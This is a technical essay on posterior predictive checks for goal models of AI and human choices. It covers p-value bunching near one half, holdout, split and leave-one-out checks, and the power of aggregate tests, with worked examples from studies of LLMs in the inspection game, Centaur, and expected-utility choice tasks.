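The largest absolute Pearson residual across suppliers is a version of the same statistic that depends on the parameters. The odd supplier's absolute residual is 7.7 when the posterior draw is 0.886 and 8.3 when it is 0.898, while the largest in a replicated dataset is usually about 2 to 3. Computing the residuals from each draw, rather than from the best estimate, compares the data with the model itself instead of with its closest fit.

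The analyst also has to decide which quantities to hold fixed across replicated datasets. Gelman and colleagues call these auxiliary statistics, and the usual one is the sample size. The choice can matter a great deal. If the odd supplier's 40 purchases come in one block, the expected number of runs is 374, about 12 below what the model predicts. When the total number of cheaper items is free to vary, the number of runs has a standard deviation of about 32 across replicated datasets, and the chance of 374 runs or fewer is about 0.35. If the analyst fixes the total at 1,784, as the runs test does, the standard deviation falls to 8.6 and the chance to about 0.08.

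No list of statistics can cover every possible failure, as Säilynoja and colleagues note for both visual and numerical checks. The lowest supplier rate works here only because the analyst thought of grouping by supplier. If the agent had instead behaved oddly on rush orders, and those orders were spread evenly over the suppliers, the same check would have found nothing. Computing each statistic separately for every condition of the experiment is a sensible habit. *Meta-Amortized Cognitive Modeling* (2026) does this for human decision data. It takes 500 posterior draws per participant, simulates that participant's own trials from each draw, and compares response shares and five quantiles of the response times at each level of every experimental condition.

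### Graphical checks for choice models

Economists and transport planners have long fitted softmax models to human choices, but have mostly judged these models by comparing them with each other. In *Check yourself before you wreck yourself*, Brathwaite (2018) argues that the best model in such a comparison may still fit poorly. He proposes seven plots that compare the real choices with choices simulated from the fitted model. The plots don't require a Bayesian analysis, because the parameters can be drawn from a normal distribution centered on the maximum-likelihood estimate, with a covariance taken from the curvature of the likelihood.

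Brathwaite tested the plots on a well-known 1998 study by Brownstone and Train, who asked 4,654 households to choose among six vehicles with different fuels and body types. Their softmax model has 21 parameters, nearly all statistically significant with plausible signs.

| Plot | What it compares in real and replicated datasets | Result for the vehicle model |
|---|---|---|
| Log-predictive | Log likelihood of all the choices | No misfit: 52% of replicated values were below the real one |
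| Market share | Number of households choosing each fuel type | No clear misfit |
| Binned reliability | Share choosing an option, by predicted probability | Unreliable predictions for methanol vehicles |
| Binned marginal | Share choosing an option, by the value of one variable | Wrong relationship between price and the choice of a sport utility vehicle |
| Simulated histogram | Number choosing an option that has a given feature | 835 chose regular cars costing 2 cents a mile to run, more than in 96% of replicated datasets |
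| Simulated density | Distribution of a variable among those who chose the option | Wrong distribution of relative prices for electric cars |
| Simulated cumulative distribution | The same distribution, without smoothing | Real curve at or beyond the edge of the simulated ones for most prices of sport utility vehicles |

The two plots that summarize the whole dataset showed no problem, but all five finer ones did. The simulated histogram is weak evidence by itself, since about one plot in 25 would show a count that high by chance, and an analyst who goes through every variable will draw many plots. The price plots are more convincing because the real curve departs from the simulated ones over a wide range.

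Brathwaite warns that the market share plot is of little use when the model has a separate constant for every option but one, because the score equation then guarantees that predicted and observed shares match. The plot is still informative for goal models without such constants and for many of the more complex choice models.

The last three plots start from the choice and show the circumstances in which it was made, an approach Rubin suggested in 1984 for yes/no models. For the purchasing agent, an analyst can take the 216 purchases of the more expensive item and count how many came from each supplier. The goal model predicts about four from each supplier, but 20 came from the odd one. For shopping agents like those of Allouah and colleagues, the analyst could plot the page positions of the products bought. Brathwaite also gives a semi-automatic recipe that goes through every option and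 every available variable, including those the model leaves out. When the options have no fixed labels, like products on a page, the analyst can use an important feature as the label or compare the chosen options with the rest.

Finding misfit is easier than fixing it. Brathwaite used the plots to build an expanded vehicle model, which raised the log likelihood on the fitted data by 80, from −7,392 to −7,312. The new model has 82 parameters, judging by the published values of the Akaike information criterion, which penalizes parameters. On held-out data, the log likelihood rose by only 1.5. The extra parameters improved the fit to households in the sample far more than predictions for other households, although Brathwaite reports that the changes altered the study's policy conclusions.

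### Real history or simulated history

The purchasing agent makes each purchase in a fresh context, so the analyst can simulate the purchases in any order. In a repeated game or a long session, the goal model predicts each choice from what happened before, and the analyst has to choose which history to use. A one-step-ahead check computes the probability of each choice given the real history before it. In a free-running simulation, the model's simulated choices become the history for its later predictions. A posterior predictive check normally uses a free-running simulation to generate the replicated dataset.

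Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, illustrate the difference between one-step prediction and free simulation with a task in which a participant chooses repeatedly between two slot machines. One pays out 80% of the time and the other 20%, and after 50 trials the two swap without warning. If a participant changes machines once, a few trials after the swap, a model that repeats the previous choice with high probability correctly predicts every choice but one. When the model generates its own sequence of choices, it tends to stay on whichever machine it started with, and its rare changes are unrelated to the payouts. Its one-step predictions are good because they are based on the participant's real choices, which already reflect the participant's learning.

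They applied the same distinction to Centaur, an LLM fine-tuned on human choices from 160 experiments to stand in for human participants. Here the LLM is the model and people are the system it describes, but the statistics are the same. On the slot machine task, Centaur predicted the next choice better than Llama 3.1 (70B), the LLM it was fine-tuned from. In free-running simulation, it adapted to the swap more weakly than Llama did, and in some of the 32 runs it never adapted. On a second task, people explore more when they have more choices left. Centaur predicted their choices about as well as a standard learning model did, but its simulated choices didn't show this effect. On a card-sorting test outside its training data, Centaur did worse than a specialized model at both prediction and simulation.

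*Centaur* (2024), which introduced the system, had reached a more favorable conclusion from its own free-running simulations. In one of the three experiments it simulated, some people plan ahead, some repeat what paid off, and others do a mixture, and Centaur's simulated participants covered the same range. The two papers used mostly different tasks and different statistics, so both results can be right. A simulator can reproduce the spread of learning styles in one task and still miss the effect that another task is designed to measure. The slot machine result is also less direct than the others, because its "participants" were simulations of a simple learning model rather than people.

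A failure in a free-running simulation doesn't show where the model went wrong, because small errors at each step can add up, and one early wrong choice can lead to a history that the real agent never experienced. One-step residuals locate the error better, since each one belongs to a particular situation. But a good one-step score may come more from the agent's tendency to repeat itself than from the goal in the model.

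### Language models in the inspection game

Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, ran both types of check on LLMs. Mentalization is the ability to infer what others believe and use this in one's own choices. In the inspection game, one of the two games they used to study it, an employee decides whether to work or shirk while an employer decides whether to inspect. The employee does better by working if the employer inspects and by shirking otherwise, so each player gains from predicting the other. The LLM always played the employee, for 150 rounds, against a fixed algorithm that adapted to its choices.

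The researchers compared seven groups of LLM agents with 67 people. Gemini 2.0 Flash, DeepSeek's chat model and GPT-4.1 each played under a normal prompt and under a "social chain-of-thought" prompt, which asks the agent to predict the opponent's move before each choice. These six groups had 49 or 50 agents each. GPT-5, which reasons without such a prompt, played only under the normal one, with 100 agents.

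They fitted four candidate models to each group:

- Under mixed equilibrium, the agent works with a constant probability and ignores the history.
- Under reinforcement learning, the agent learns from its own payoffs which action is better.
- Under fictitious play, the agent estimates from the employer's past moves how likely an inspection is.
- Under influence play, the agent also allows for the effect of its own moves on the employer.

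In the last two, the goal is to earn the payoff, and the models differ in what the agent believes. If q is the agent's estimate that the employer will not inspect, the probability of working is σ(15β(2 − 4q)), where σ is the logistic function and 15β is the choice sensitivity. With a sensitivity of 1.5 and q = 0.25, for example, the agent works with a probability of 82%. Influence play updates the estimate after every round:

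qₜ = qₜ₋₁ + η(eₜ₋₁ − qₜ₋₁) + κ(wₜ₋₁ − w*ₜ₋₁)

Here e is 1 if the employer did not inspect, w is 1 if the agent worked, and w* is the work rate that the agent thinks the employer expects. The weight η sets how much the agent learns from the employer's moves. If κ is above zero, an agent that has just worked expects the employer to inspect less, which gives it a reason to shirk next. Setting κ to zero gives fictitious play.

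Sohail and colleagues chose among the four models using the leave-one-out information criterion, which estimates how well a model predicts each choice when that choice is left out of the fit. Lower scores are better. This is a one-step score because the model predicts each choice from the real history. Influence play scored best for the people, for GPT-5, and for Gemini and GPT-4.1 with the chain-of-thought prompt. Fictitious play scored best for DeepSeek with that prompt. Under the normal prompt, reinforcement learning scored best for DeepSeek and GPT-4.1, and no learning model scored better than the constant probability for Gemini.

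For the posterior predictive check, the researchers then took 2,000 draws from the posterior of each winning model. For each draw, they simulated a full dataset with the same number of agents and rounds, using the model's own history. They computed three statistics, averaged over the group: the share of rounds in which the agent worked, the share in which it switched from its previous choice, and the mean payoff on a scale from 0 to 1. For each statistic, they subtracted the real value from the 2,000 simulated ones. They accepted the model if more than 97.5% of the differences lay between −0.05 and 0.05 (the region of practical equivalence), rejected it if fewer than 2.5% did, and otherwise made no decision.

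The table gives each real value followed by the simulated mean, with an asterisk where the model passed. The third column shows the leave-one-out score converted to the typical (geometric mean) probability that the winning model gave to the agent's actual choice.

| Group | Winning model | One-step probability | Work rate | Switch rate | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | Influence play | 54% | 0.336 / 0.352* | 0.455 / 0.479* | 0.545 / 0.524* |
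| DeepSeek | Reinforcement learning | 95% | 0.014 / 0.662 | 0.004 / 0.066 | 0.359 / 0.542 |
| DeepSeek, chain of thought | Fictitious play | 70% | 0.396 / 0.342 | 0.393 / 0.396* | 0.502 / 0.530* |
| Gemini, chain of thought | Influence play | 69% | 0.234 / 0.261* | 0.223 / 0.292 | 0.448 / 0.465* |
| GPT-4.1 | Reinforcement learning | 84% | 0.048 / 0.591 | 0.044 / 0.091 | 0.371 / 0.518 |
| GPT-4.1, chain of thought | Influence play | 55% | 0.466 / 0.436* | 0.696 / 0.687* | 0.556 / 0.521* |
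| GPT-5 | Influence play | 57% | 0.343 / 0.324* | 0.531 / 0.426 | 0.533 / 0.516* |

The two groups with the best one-step predictions have by far the worst simulations. DeepSeek shirked in almost every round, so a model that sees the real history can give each next choice a probability of about 95%. When the same model runs freely, its simulated agents work in 66% of rounds. Sohail and colleagues found that the simulated probability of working drifted slowly upwards, while the real rate stayed near zero. A small error in each round can produce such a drift. Suppose a model gives an agent that has always shirked a 2% chance in each round of switching permanently to work. For an agent that never works, the model gives each actual choice a probability of 98%, but over 150 free-running rounds its simulated agents work 69% of the time on average.

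The constant-probability model, which lost to reinforcement learning for DeepSeek, would almost certainly have matched the work rate, because that rate is its only parameter. It would also have passed on the switch rate. An agent that works in 1.4% of rounds, choosing independently each time, switches in at most 2.8% of them. That is seven times the real 0.4%, but still well within the tolerance of 0.05 (5 percentage points). A fixed tolerance that wide is too loose for behavior this rare.

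GPT-5's winning model passed on the work rate and the payoff but failed on the switch rate, predicting 0.426 when the real rate was 0.531. The number of runs is the number of switches plus one, so this comparison is a runs test with simulated run counts. Over 150 rounds, GPT-5 had about 80 runs on average and its model about 64. An agent working independently in 34.3% of rounds would switch at a rate of 0.451, so GPT-5 alternated more than independent choices would, and the model's simulated agents didn't. The failure matters for the claim that GPT-5 anticipates the employer's reactions, because a higher κ went with more switching among the people, and influence play should therefore do best on the switch rate. Influence play still beat the constant probability for GPT-5 by 1,153 units of leave-one-out log probability, with a standard error of 40. It therefore helps predict GPT-5's next move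 but doesn't fully explain how GPT-5 plays.

The equivalence region also gives different answers from a p-value. Of the 12 results that passed, nine have a real value outside the published 95% interval of the simulated ones. For the people, the real payoff was 0.545 and the interval was 0.51 to 0.53. A posterior predictive p-value would flag these as misfit, since averages over thousands of choices vary little by chance. The equivalence region tests whether the simulations come close enough, which is reasonable for a model nobody expects to be exact. Whether 0.05 is close enough depends on the statistic. The mean payoffs of the groups in the table range from 0.359 to 0.556, so a model could be off by a quarter of that range and still pass.

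The sample sizes overstate the amount of independent evidence. Gemini, DeepSeek and GPT-4.1 ran at temperature zero, and the researchers found almost no variation between agents in the same group. Each prompt showed only the last ten rounds, whereas the learning models carry their estimates forward from the first round.

For the second game, rock-paper-scissors against opponents of three levels of sophistication, Sohail and colleagues tested the winning models by parameter recovery. They simulated choices from known parameters and checked whether fitting the models to those choices returned the same parameters. Good recovery shows that the estimates are trustworthy if the model is right, but it doesn't compare the model with the real choices.

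The learning models differ mainly in how the agent responds to what the employer did in the previous round, but none of the three statistics in the inspection game depends on that. Two models could produce the same overall work rate, switch rate and payoff while responding to an inspection in opposite ways. The share of rounds worked after an inspection and the share worked after no inspection would test this response directly, and the analyst could compute both from the same 2,000 replicated datasets.

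## Why posterior predictive p-values bunch near one half

A posterior predictive check uses the same choices twice, first to fit the goal model and then to test it. Fitting moves the model's predictions towards the data, so the data tend to look typical of the model even when the model is wrong. In the purchasing example, the check on the total number of cheaper items gave a p-value of almost exactly 0.5, as it would have for nearly any total.

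An ordinary p-value is easy to interpret because it is uniform when the null hypothesis is true, so it falls below 0.05 in 5% of datasets. Statisticians call such a p-value calibrated, which is different from the calibration of predicted probabilities. Moran, Blei and Ranganath (2019) explain in *Holdout Predictive Checks for Bayesian Model Criticism* that a p-value of 0.4 is unremarkable if a true model gives uniform p-values, but may be a sign of misfit if a true model gives values that nearly all lie close to 0.5.

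### The extreme case

Suppose an analyst models n measurements as draws from a normal distribution with a known variance σ² and an unknown mean μ, and puts a flat prior on μ. The posterior for μ is then a normal distribution centered on the sample mean ȳ, with variance σ²/n. The mean of a replicated dataset varies around the drawn μ with a further variance of σ²/n, so overall:

ȳʳᵉᵖ ~ Normal(ȳ, 2σ²/n)

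This distribution is symmetric around the observed mean ȳ, so exactly half of the replicated means are larger than ȳ, and the p-value is 0.5 whatever the data.

A prior that isn't flat changes this only slightly. If the prior for μ is normal with mean μ₀ and variance σ₀², the p-value is:

p = 1 − Φ((1 − ρ)(ȳ − μ₀) / √((1 + ρ)σ²/n)), where ρ = σ₀² / (σ₀² + σ²/n)

As n grows, the numerator shrinks in proportion to 1/n and the denominator only in proportion to 1/√n, so the p-value approaches 0.5. As Moran and colleagues point out, the check only measures how close the posterior mean is to the sample mean. The formula doesn't depend on the shape of the data, so the p-value goes to 0.5 even if the data come from a Cauchy distribution, whose tails are so heavy that it has no mean.

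The same happens with the success rate in binary choices. If a goal model gives every choice the same probability, with a flat prior on that probability, and the system takes the action k times out of n, the posterior is centered very close to k/n. The replicated share of successes is centered there too, so about half of the replicated datasets have more successes than the real one. If the purchasing agent had bought the cheaper item 1,200 times instead of 1,784, the replicated totals would have been centered on 1,200, and the p-value would still have been about 0.5. It would also be about 0.5 if the agent had bought the cheaper item in each of its first 1,784 purchases and never afterwards.

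### How strong the bunching is

Most statistics are less closely tied to the fitted parameters than these two, so their p-values bunch less. If the model is true, the ordinary p-value at the true parameter value is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. A posterior predictive check averages it with the p-values at other plausible parameter values, which pulls the result towards the middle. Xiao-Li Meng showed in 1994 that if the parameters are drawn from the prior and the data from the model, the posterior predictive p-value averages one half and varies less than a uniform one. It usually falls below 0.05 far less than 5% of the time, though it can do so up to 10% of the time.

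Two papers from 2000, one by Bayarri and Berger and one by Robins, van der Vaart and Ventura, worked out how posterior predictive p-values behave in large samples. Moran and colleagues summarize the second as showing that the p-value is always 0.5 if the statistic is perfectly correlated with the fitted parameters, and uniformly distributed if the two are independent. For cases in between, suppose r is the correlation between the statistic and the value that the fitted parameters predict for it. If the model is true and the statistic is roughly normal, the p-value behaves like 1 − Φ(Z), where Z is normal with mean 0 and variance (1 − r²)/(1 + r²). At r² = 0.5, a true model gets a p-value below 0.05 only about 0.2% of the time.

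This explains the run count in the purchasing example. A count 12 below expected had a p-value of 0.35 when the total number of cheaper items could vary, and 0.08 when it was fixed. The number of runs depends mostly on that total (r² is about 0.87), and the model had already been fitted to the total.

Gelman and others reply that these p-values need not be uniform to be useful. They read the p-value as the probability, given this model and these data, that a new dataset would have a statistic at least as large as the observed one. On that reading, 0.5 is the right answer for the total number of cheaper items, because the model does reproduce the overall rate. But the 0.5 isn't evidence for the attributed goal, since any goal model with a free rate would get it. I find the reply less convincing for a statistic like the run count, because an analyst who sees 0.35 can't tell from that number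 alone that a true model would give a value that low only about 8% of the time. As Li and Huggins (2022) note in *Calibrated Model Criticism Using Split Predictive Checks*, plotting the replicated datasets doesn't avoid the problem, because the plot makes the same comparison.

One repair, from Robins and colleagues, is to recalibrate the p-value. The analyst treats each replicated dataset as if it were real, refits the model to it, and computes its p-value. The recalibrated p-value is the proportion of these that are at or below the real p-value. For the run count, this would turn 0.35 into about 0.08. It doesn't help with the sample mean, because every p-value is 0.5 plus simulation noise, so the rank of the real one is random. Moran and colleagues show that the recalibrated p-value for the mean is uniform whether the data are normal or Cauchy. Recalibration corrects the bunching, but it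 can't make an uninformative statistic detect misfit. Refitting the model to every replicated dataset also adds computation.

### Holding out part of the data

In a holdout predictive check, the analyst fits the model to one part of the data and computes the statistic on the rest. The replicated datasets are the same size as the held-out part and come from the posterior predictive distribution given the first part. Because the fit does not use the held-out data, Moran and colleagues could prove that the p-value is uniform in large samples if the model is true and the statistic is approximately normal.

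For the sample mean, the held-out average and the replicated average now vary independently around the average of the fitted half, with the same variance. If the data are Cauchy, the probability that the check rejects the normal model approaches 1 as the sample grows. Averages of Cauchy data don't converge, so the averages of the two halves differ by far more than the normal model allows.

In two sets of simulations and one analysis of real text, the holdout check detected misfit that the ordinary check usually or always missed:

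- **Regression.** A model with 100 coefficients, fitted to 50 observations, overfitted badly when its prior was wide. The holdout check rejected it. The ordinary p-values stayed around 0.5, and so did the recalibrated ones on average.
- **Factor analysis.** When a linear model was fitted to 1,000 observations from a nonlinear process, the ordinary check rejected it in 12.6% of simulations and the holdout check in 63.2%. When the linear model was true, the holdout p-values were not exactly uniform, but they did not collapse to 0.5.
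- **News articles.** In a model that describes each article as a mixture of topics, the ordinary p-value stayed near 0.5 with up to 1,000 topics. The holdout check began to reject the model beyond 200 topics. With too few topics, it did not reject.

Moran and colleagues explain that a model that is too simple can compensate by making vaguer predictions, so real data look ordinary among its varied simulations. A goal model with the wrong utilities and a low choice sensitivity could pass a holdout check in the same way.

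Holding out data reduces power when the ordinary check would have worked. Suppose a statistic is independent of the fitted parameters, so the ordinary p-value is already uniform, and the test detects some departure 80% of the time. If the analyst holds out half the data and computes the statistic only on that half, the detection rate falls to about 50%. The p-value also depends on the split, and the method can't be used with statistics that need all the observations together. Bayarri and Berger's alternative, the partial predictive check, removes the statistic's influence from the fit without setting data aside. It is calibrated, but the analyst has to derive it separately for each statistic, and it can be hard to compute.

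### Choosing the split

The split determines which errors the check can detect. In the earlier example of an unannounced update, the agent bought the cheaper item 950 times in its first 1,000 purchases and 834 times in the next 1,000. If the analyst splits the purchases at random, each half contains about 892 purchases of the cheaper item, and the check does not detect the change. If the analyst fits the model to the first 1,000 purchases and checks it against the next 1,000, the replicated totals are centered on about 950 with a standard deviation of about 10, and the real total of 834 is almost 12 standard deviations lower.

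Li and Huggins, who independently developed the same method as the "single split predictive check", found this effect in records of 327,346 flights from New York in 2013. They fitted a regression model of delay length on month, day of the week and distance. The ordinary check gave a two-sided p-value of 0.132. A single split check with held-out flights spread over the whole year gave 0.626. When the model predicted later flights from earlier ones, the p-value was below 0.001.

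With grouped data, an analyst can similarly hold out some observations from every group or hold out whole groups. In simulations with 20 to 200 groups, holding out whole groups was better at detecting a wrong model of how the groups differ. Holding out part of each group was better when the error lay within the groups, although an ordinary check with a suitable statistic did better still. The analyst should therefore hold out whole suppliers to test whether the purchasing agent's goal carries over to a new supplier.

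### Divided split checks

More data doesn't always increase the power of a single split check. Li and Huggins prove that if the fitted model can match the average value of the statistic, the power of a two-sided 5% test levels off at a fixed value. For the mean of independent observations, this value is:

power → 2Φ(−1.96/ρ)

Here ρ is the true standard deviation of the observations divided by the one the model assumes. In one simulation, the model was a Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its mean, but the counts had a mean of 2 and a variance of 402. Even with an error this large, the power stayed around 0.9 as the sample grew. When the real data varied less than the model assumed, the power was near zero. The ordinary check on the same statistic had power near zero in all these cases.

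The purchasing agent could have the same problem in a long conversation. If its residuals had a lag-1 autocorrelation of 0.3, the share of cheaper items would have about 1.9 times the variance the goal model assumes. A single split check on that share would reject the model only about 15% of the time, no matter how many purchases the agent made.

To fix this, Li and Huggins divide the data into k parts and run a single split check in each, fitting the model to half of the part and checking the other half. If the model is true, the k p-values should look like draws from a uniform distribution. They test this with the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which uses the largest gap between the observed and uniform cumulative distributions. Under regularity conditions, the combined p-value is calibrated in large samples if k grows more slowly than the square root of the number of observations, N, and Li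 and Huggins recommend k = N^0.49. The power approaches 1 whenever the individual p-values are not uniform.

They tested this on the flight data with a simpler model of the delays. As the datasets grew from 500 to 5,000 flights, the divided check quickly reached a power of 1 on a statistic based on the average delay, while the single check stayed at about 0.5 and the ordinary check at 0. All three did well on a mean squared error statistic.

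Dividing the data is a drawback when there isn't much of it. Li and Huggins fitted a normal distribution to 66 measurements of the speed of light from 1882. The measurements include a long tail of low values that a normal model can't produce. The table shows their two-sided p-values. Each is twice the smaller tail probability, so a value near 1 corresponds to an ordinary p-value near 0.5.

| Statistic | Ordinary check | Single split check | Divided split check |
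|---|---|---|---|
| 5th percentile | 0.004 | 0.012 | 0.592 |
| Mean | 0.996 | 0.608 | 0.533 |
| 95th percentile | 0.010 | 0.762 | 0.259 |
| Standard deviation | 0.944 | 0.000 | 0.239 |
| Mean squared error | 0.894 | 0.000 | 0.200 |

The ordinary check detected the misfit in both tails but flagged no problem with the mean or standard deviation, because the fit had matched them. The divided check detected no misfit, because each part contained only about nine measurements.

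The 2,000 purchases are also too few for the divided check. The recommended k is 41, which leaves about 24 purchases for fitting and 24 for checking in each part. The number of more expensive items among 24 purchases takes only a handful of values, so the p-values can't be uniform even if the model is true, and the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test may reject the model for that reason. The prior also carries more weight in such small fits. A flat prior on a rate counts as two extra purchases, or about 8% of the total, and Li and Huggins advise against the divided check when the prior's share is 1% or more. Their limit for the single check is 10%, which a fit to 1,000 purchases easily meets.

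### Leaving out one observation at a time

Leave-one-out methods use nearly all the data for fitting. For each observation, the analyst fits the model to all the others and computes the predicted probability of a value no larger than the one observed. If the model is true, these probabilities should be roughly uniform. Reweighting the draws from the full posterior usually gives a good approximation, so the analyst doesn't have to refit the model for each observation.

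The values are not independent, however, since any two of the fits share almost all their data. Tesso and Vehtari (2026) show in *LOO-PIT predictive model checking* that the correlation between two values shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of observations. The overall dependence is negligible if the effective number of parameters is small compared with n, and substantial otherwise. This dependence spreads the values more evenly than if they were independent, so a standard test of uniformity rejects too rarely.

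Tesso and Vehtari propose three tests that allow for dependence. Each first computes many small p-values:

- **PIET-C** asks how far each value lies in the tails of the uniform distribution.
- **POT-C** sorts the values and compares the smallest, the second smallest and so on with the range expected for that position.
- **PRIT-C** counts how many values fall below each of several points, and is designed for discrete data.

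All three then combine the small p-values by converting each one to tan((0.5 − p)π) and averaging the results. If the model is true, the upper tail of the average approximately follows a Cauchy distribution, even when the p-values are correlated.

To measure false rejections, Tesso and Vehtari simulated 5,000 datasets for each of several designs and fitted a model very close to the true one. Each dataset had 50 groups, and the model included a flexible curve made of k pieces. The table gives the share of datasets in which each test rejected at the 5% level, for four of the designs. The last two columns show standard tests that assume independence.

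| Design | PIET-C | POT-C | PRIT-C | Kolmogorov-Smirnov | Anderson-Darling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 48, 10 observations per group | 4.8% | 0.6% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.4% |
| k = 6, 10 per group | 5.0% | 3.9% | 2.2% | 0.0% | 3.2% |
| k = 12, 5 per group | 5.0% | 0.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| k = 12, 15 per group | 5.2% | 6.8% | 4.2% | 0.1% | 5.6% |

PIET-C rejected at close to the intended rate in every design, while the other two new tests rejected too rarely for complex models and small samples. In the power simulations, PIET-C was much better than its competitors at detecting data with heavier tails than the model's. But the power of the new tests dropped to zero when the data had lighter tails. In that case the values cluster around 0.5, and PIET-C responds only to values near 0 or 1. It would probably also miss an agent that behaves more regularly than its goal model predicts, such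 as an LLM that splits its answers exactly five to five on many pairs.

Yes/no choices need an extra step because their cumulative probabilities jump, and the usual method is to draw a random number within the jump. If the predicted probability of the cheaper item is 0.892, a purchase of that item gets a random number between 0.108 and 1, and any other purchase gets one between 0 and 0.108. In the purchasing example, these numbers would be almost perfectly uniform, because their distribution depends only on the overall rate. Treating each supplier's count out of 40 as one observation and leaving out the whole supplier would be more useful.

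### Sixty p-values from GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet

Helzner's July 2026 study of expected utility shows how hard it can be to interpret p-values near one half. In one task, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose which insurance claim to send for investigation. In the other, they chose among gambles on urns, some with uncertain contents, that paid $0 to $3. Each question offered two to four items from the task's pool of 30. The two LLMs, two tasks and five temperatures made 20 conditions, and Helzner fitted the goal model separately to the 300 choices in each.

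The LLM wrote an assessment of each claim or gamble and then chose based on those assessments. Helzner converted each assessment into 32 numerical features. The goal model turns the features into beliefs about the possible consequences, combines them with a utility for each consequence, and applies a softmax to the expected utilities.

For each fit, Helzner ran posterior predictive checks on three statistics: the log likelihood of the choices, the share of choices that matched the model's most probable option, and the average probability the model assigned to the chosen option. All 60 p-values were between 0.32 and 0.66, with a mean of about 0.46. Helzner concludes there is no evidence of systematic misfit.

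The most favorable reading is that the model fits well in every condition. It could have failed, because it assumes that each item has a stable value whatever else is on the menu. An LLM that preferred a claim only when certain other items were present would violate that assumption. But the p-values are too close together to be calibrated. If they were uniform, and we took just one from each of the 20 fits, the chance that all 20 would lie between 0.32 and 0.66 would be less than one in a billion. A good fit alone doesn't produce this pattern, so the statistics must also be closely tied to the fitted parameters.

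For the log likelihood, the tie follows from the score equation. At the maximum-likelihood value of the choice sensitivity, the total utility of the chosen options equals the total the model expects, so the observed log likelihood equals its expected value under the fitted model, even if the utilities are wrong. With Helzner's priors and posterior draws, this equality is no longer exact, but the data still help determine the predictions they are compared with. The average probability of the chosen option is built from the same probabilities as the log likelihood and usually rises and falls with it. The share of matches depends less directly on those probabilities.

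The model is also very flexible because it has 32 features for only 30 items. As Helzner acknowledges, it can assign any pattern of beliefs to the items, and only the prior constrains it. The expected utility of each item can therefore be anything too, so the model is in effect a softmax with a free value for each of the 30 items. It could fit the choices of an LLM that ranked the gambles by an irrelevant detail of their descriptions almost as well as those of one that weighed probabilities and payoffs. Even a convincing pass would therefore support the claim that the LLM ranks the items consistently, but would not show that it maximizes expected utility.

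The weak check matters less for Helzner's main comparison of how choice sensitivity changes with temperature. For GPT-4o, sensitivity fell as temperature rose in both tasks, with a posterior probability of at least 98% that the slope was negative. For Claude, the data were inconclusive. Helzner presents these as comparisons within one design and warns against treating them as measures of how rational each LLM is.

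Helzner calls a passed check "necessary (not sufficient)" for trusting such comparisons. In an earlier post in *Probing the SEU Model*, Helzner (2026) writes that "PPC tests only the discrepancies one chooses to compute" and names one that the three statistics could miss, the distribution of choices within a problem when more than one option is plausible. The data for such a check already exist, because each of the roughly 100 problems in a condition appeared three times with the options in different positions. The analyst could count the problems in which the LLM chose the same item all three times, or compute the share of choices that went to the first position, and compare the result with the replicated datasets.

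## How much power global tests have against localized misfit

A check can pass a wrong goal model because it uses the data twice. Even when the p-value is exactly right, a check can also miss an error confined to a few situations, because that error has little effect on a statistic that averages over all situations. The size of the effect depends on the share of choices the model mispredicts and on whether the analyst puts those choices in the same group.

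### Dilution

Suppose a goal model predicts an action with probability p in each of N choices, and in a fraction f of them the true rate differs from p by d. The overall rate then moves by f·d. Its standard error is √(p(1−p)/N), which shrinks only with the square root of N. A two-sided 5% test has 80% power when the shift is 2.8 standard errors. Setting f·d equal to that and solving for N gives the sample size needed to see the error in the overall rate:

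N(overall) = 7.85 p(1−p) / (f²d²)

If the analyst tests only the affected choices, the shift is the full d, but there are only fN choices:

N(region) = 7.85 p(1−p) / (f d²)

When misfit is confined to a fraction f of the choices, detecting it from the overall rate takes 1/f times as many total choices as testing that region alone. For example, with p = 0.9 and an error of 10 percentage points in 2% of the choices, a test of the overall rate requires about 177,000 choices. A test of the region requires about 71 choices from that region, or about 3,500 in all.

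The odd supplier's error is larger, at 40 points. If the analyst had fixed the prediction at 0.9 in advance, the overall rate would still be only 0.8 points below that, or 1.2 standard errors, and the test would reject the model 22% of the time. Rejecting it 80% of the time would take about 11,000 purchases. Eight purchases from the odd supplier would be enough to reach that power if the analyst rejected the model whenever five or fewer were the cheaper item. This rule rejects the model 3.8% of the time if the true rate is 0.9, and 86% of the time if it is 0.5.

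An analyst who doesn't know which supplier is odd has to test all 50. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% false alarm rate among the tests, so each runs at 0.1%. This raises the factor 7.85 to 17.1, which makes the required sample 2.2 times as large as for a single test. With 1,000 regions it would be 3.1 times as large, whereas a test of the overall rate would need 1,000 times as many choices as a test of the region with the misfit.

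### The same purchases in different cells

Fitting the model makes the overall rate even less useful, because the prediction moves to 0.892 and the shift disappears. The analyst has to divide the purchases into cells and compute X². The noncentrality parameter shows how much of the error a given division can detect:

λ = Σ_g n_g (π_g − p̄)² / (p̄(1 − p̄))

Here n_g is the number of choices in cell g, π_g is the true rate there, and p̄ is the fitted prediction. λ is 0 if the model is right, and otherwise is approximately the amount by which the model's error raises the average of X². The power follows from the noncentral chi-square distribution, which has mean df + λ and variance 2(df + 2λ), where df is the degrees of freedom.

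With 40 purchases in a cell, each squared gap from the predicted count of 35.68 is divided by 40 × 0.892 × 0.108 = 3.85. When the cells are suppliers, the odd supplier contributes (20 − 35.68)² / 3.85 = 63.8, and the other 49 together contribute 1.3. When the cells are weeks and the odd supplier's purchases are spread as evenly as possible, 40 weeks contain one of them and 10 contain none. The expected counts for the two kinds of week are 35.6 and 36, both very close to 35.68.

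| Check on the 2,000 purchases | Degrees of freedom | λ | Power from λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall rate after fitting | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| X² over 50 weeks | 49 | 0.33 | 5.4% |
| X² over 10 groups of five suppliers | 9 | 12.0 | 66% |
| X² over 50 suppliers | 49 | 65.1 | 99.8% |
| X² over 50 suppliers, each split into two half-years | 99 | 65.1 | 98% |

The formula assumes that counts vary as much as the fitted model predicts, which isn't quite true here. The odd supplier's count has a standard deviation of 3.2 instead of 2.0, and about 4% of the time it reaches 26 or more, which is harder to detect. Allowing for this lowers the power of the test over suppliers to about 98%. In the weekly test, counts vary slightly less than the model predicts, so it rejects about 4% of the time. The analyst would typically see an X² of about 48 on 49 degrees of freedom, which looks like an excellent fit.

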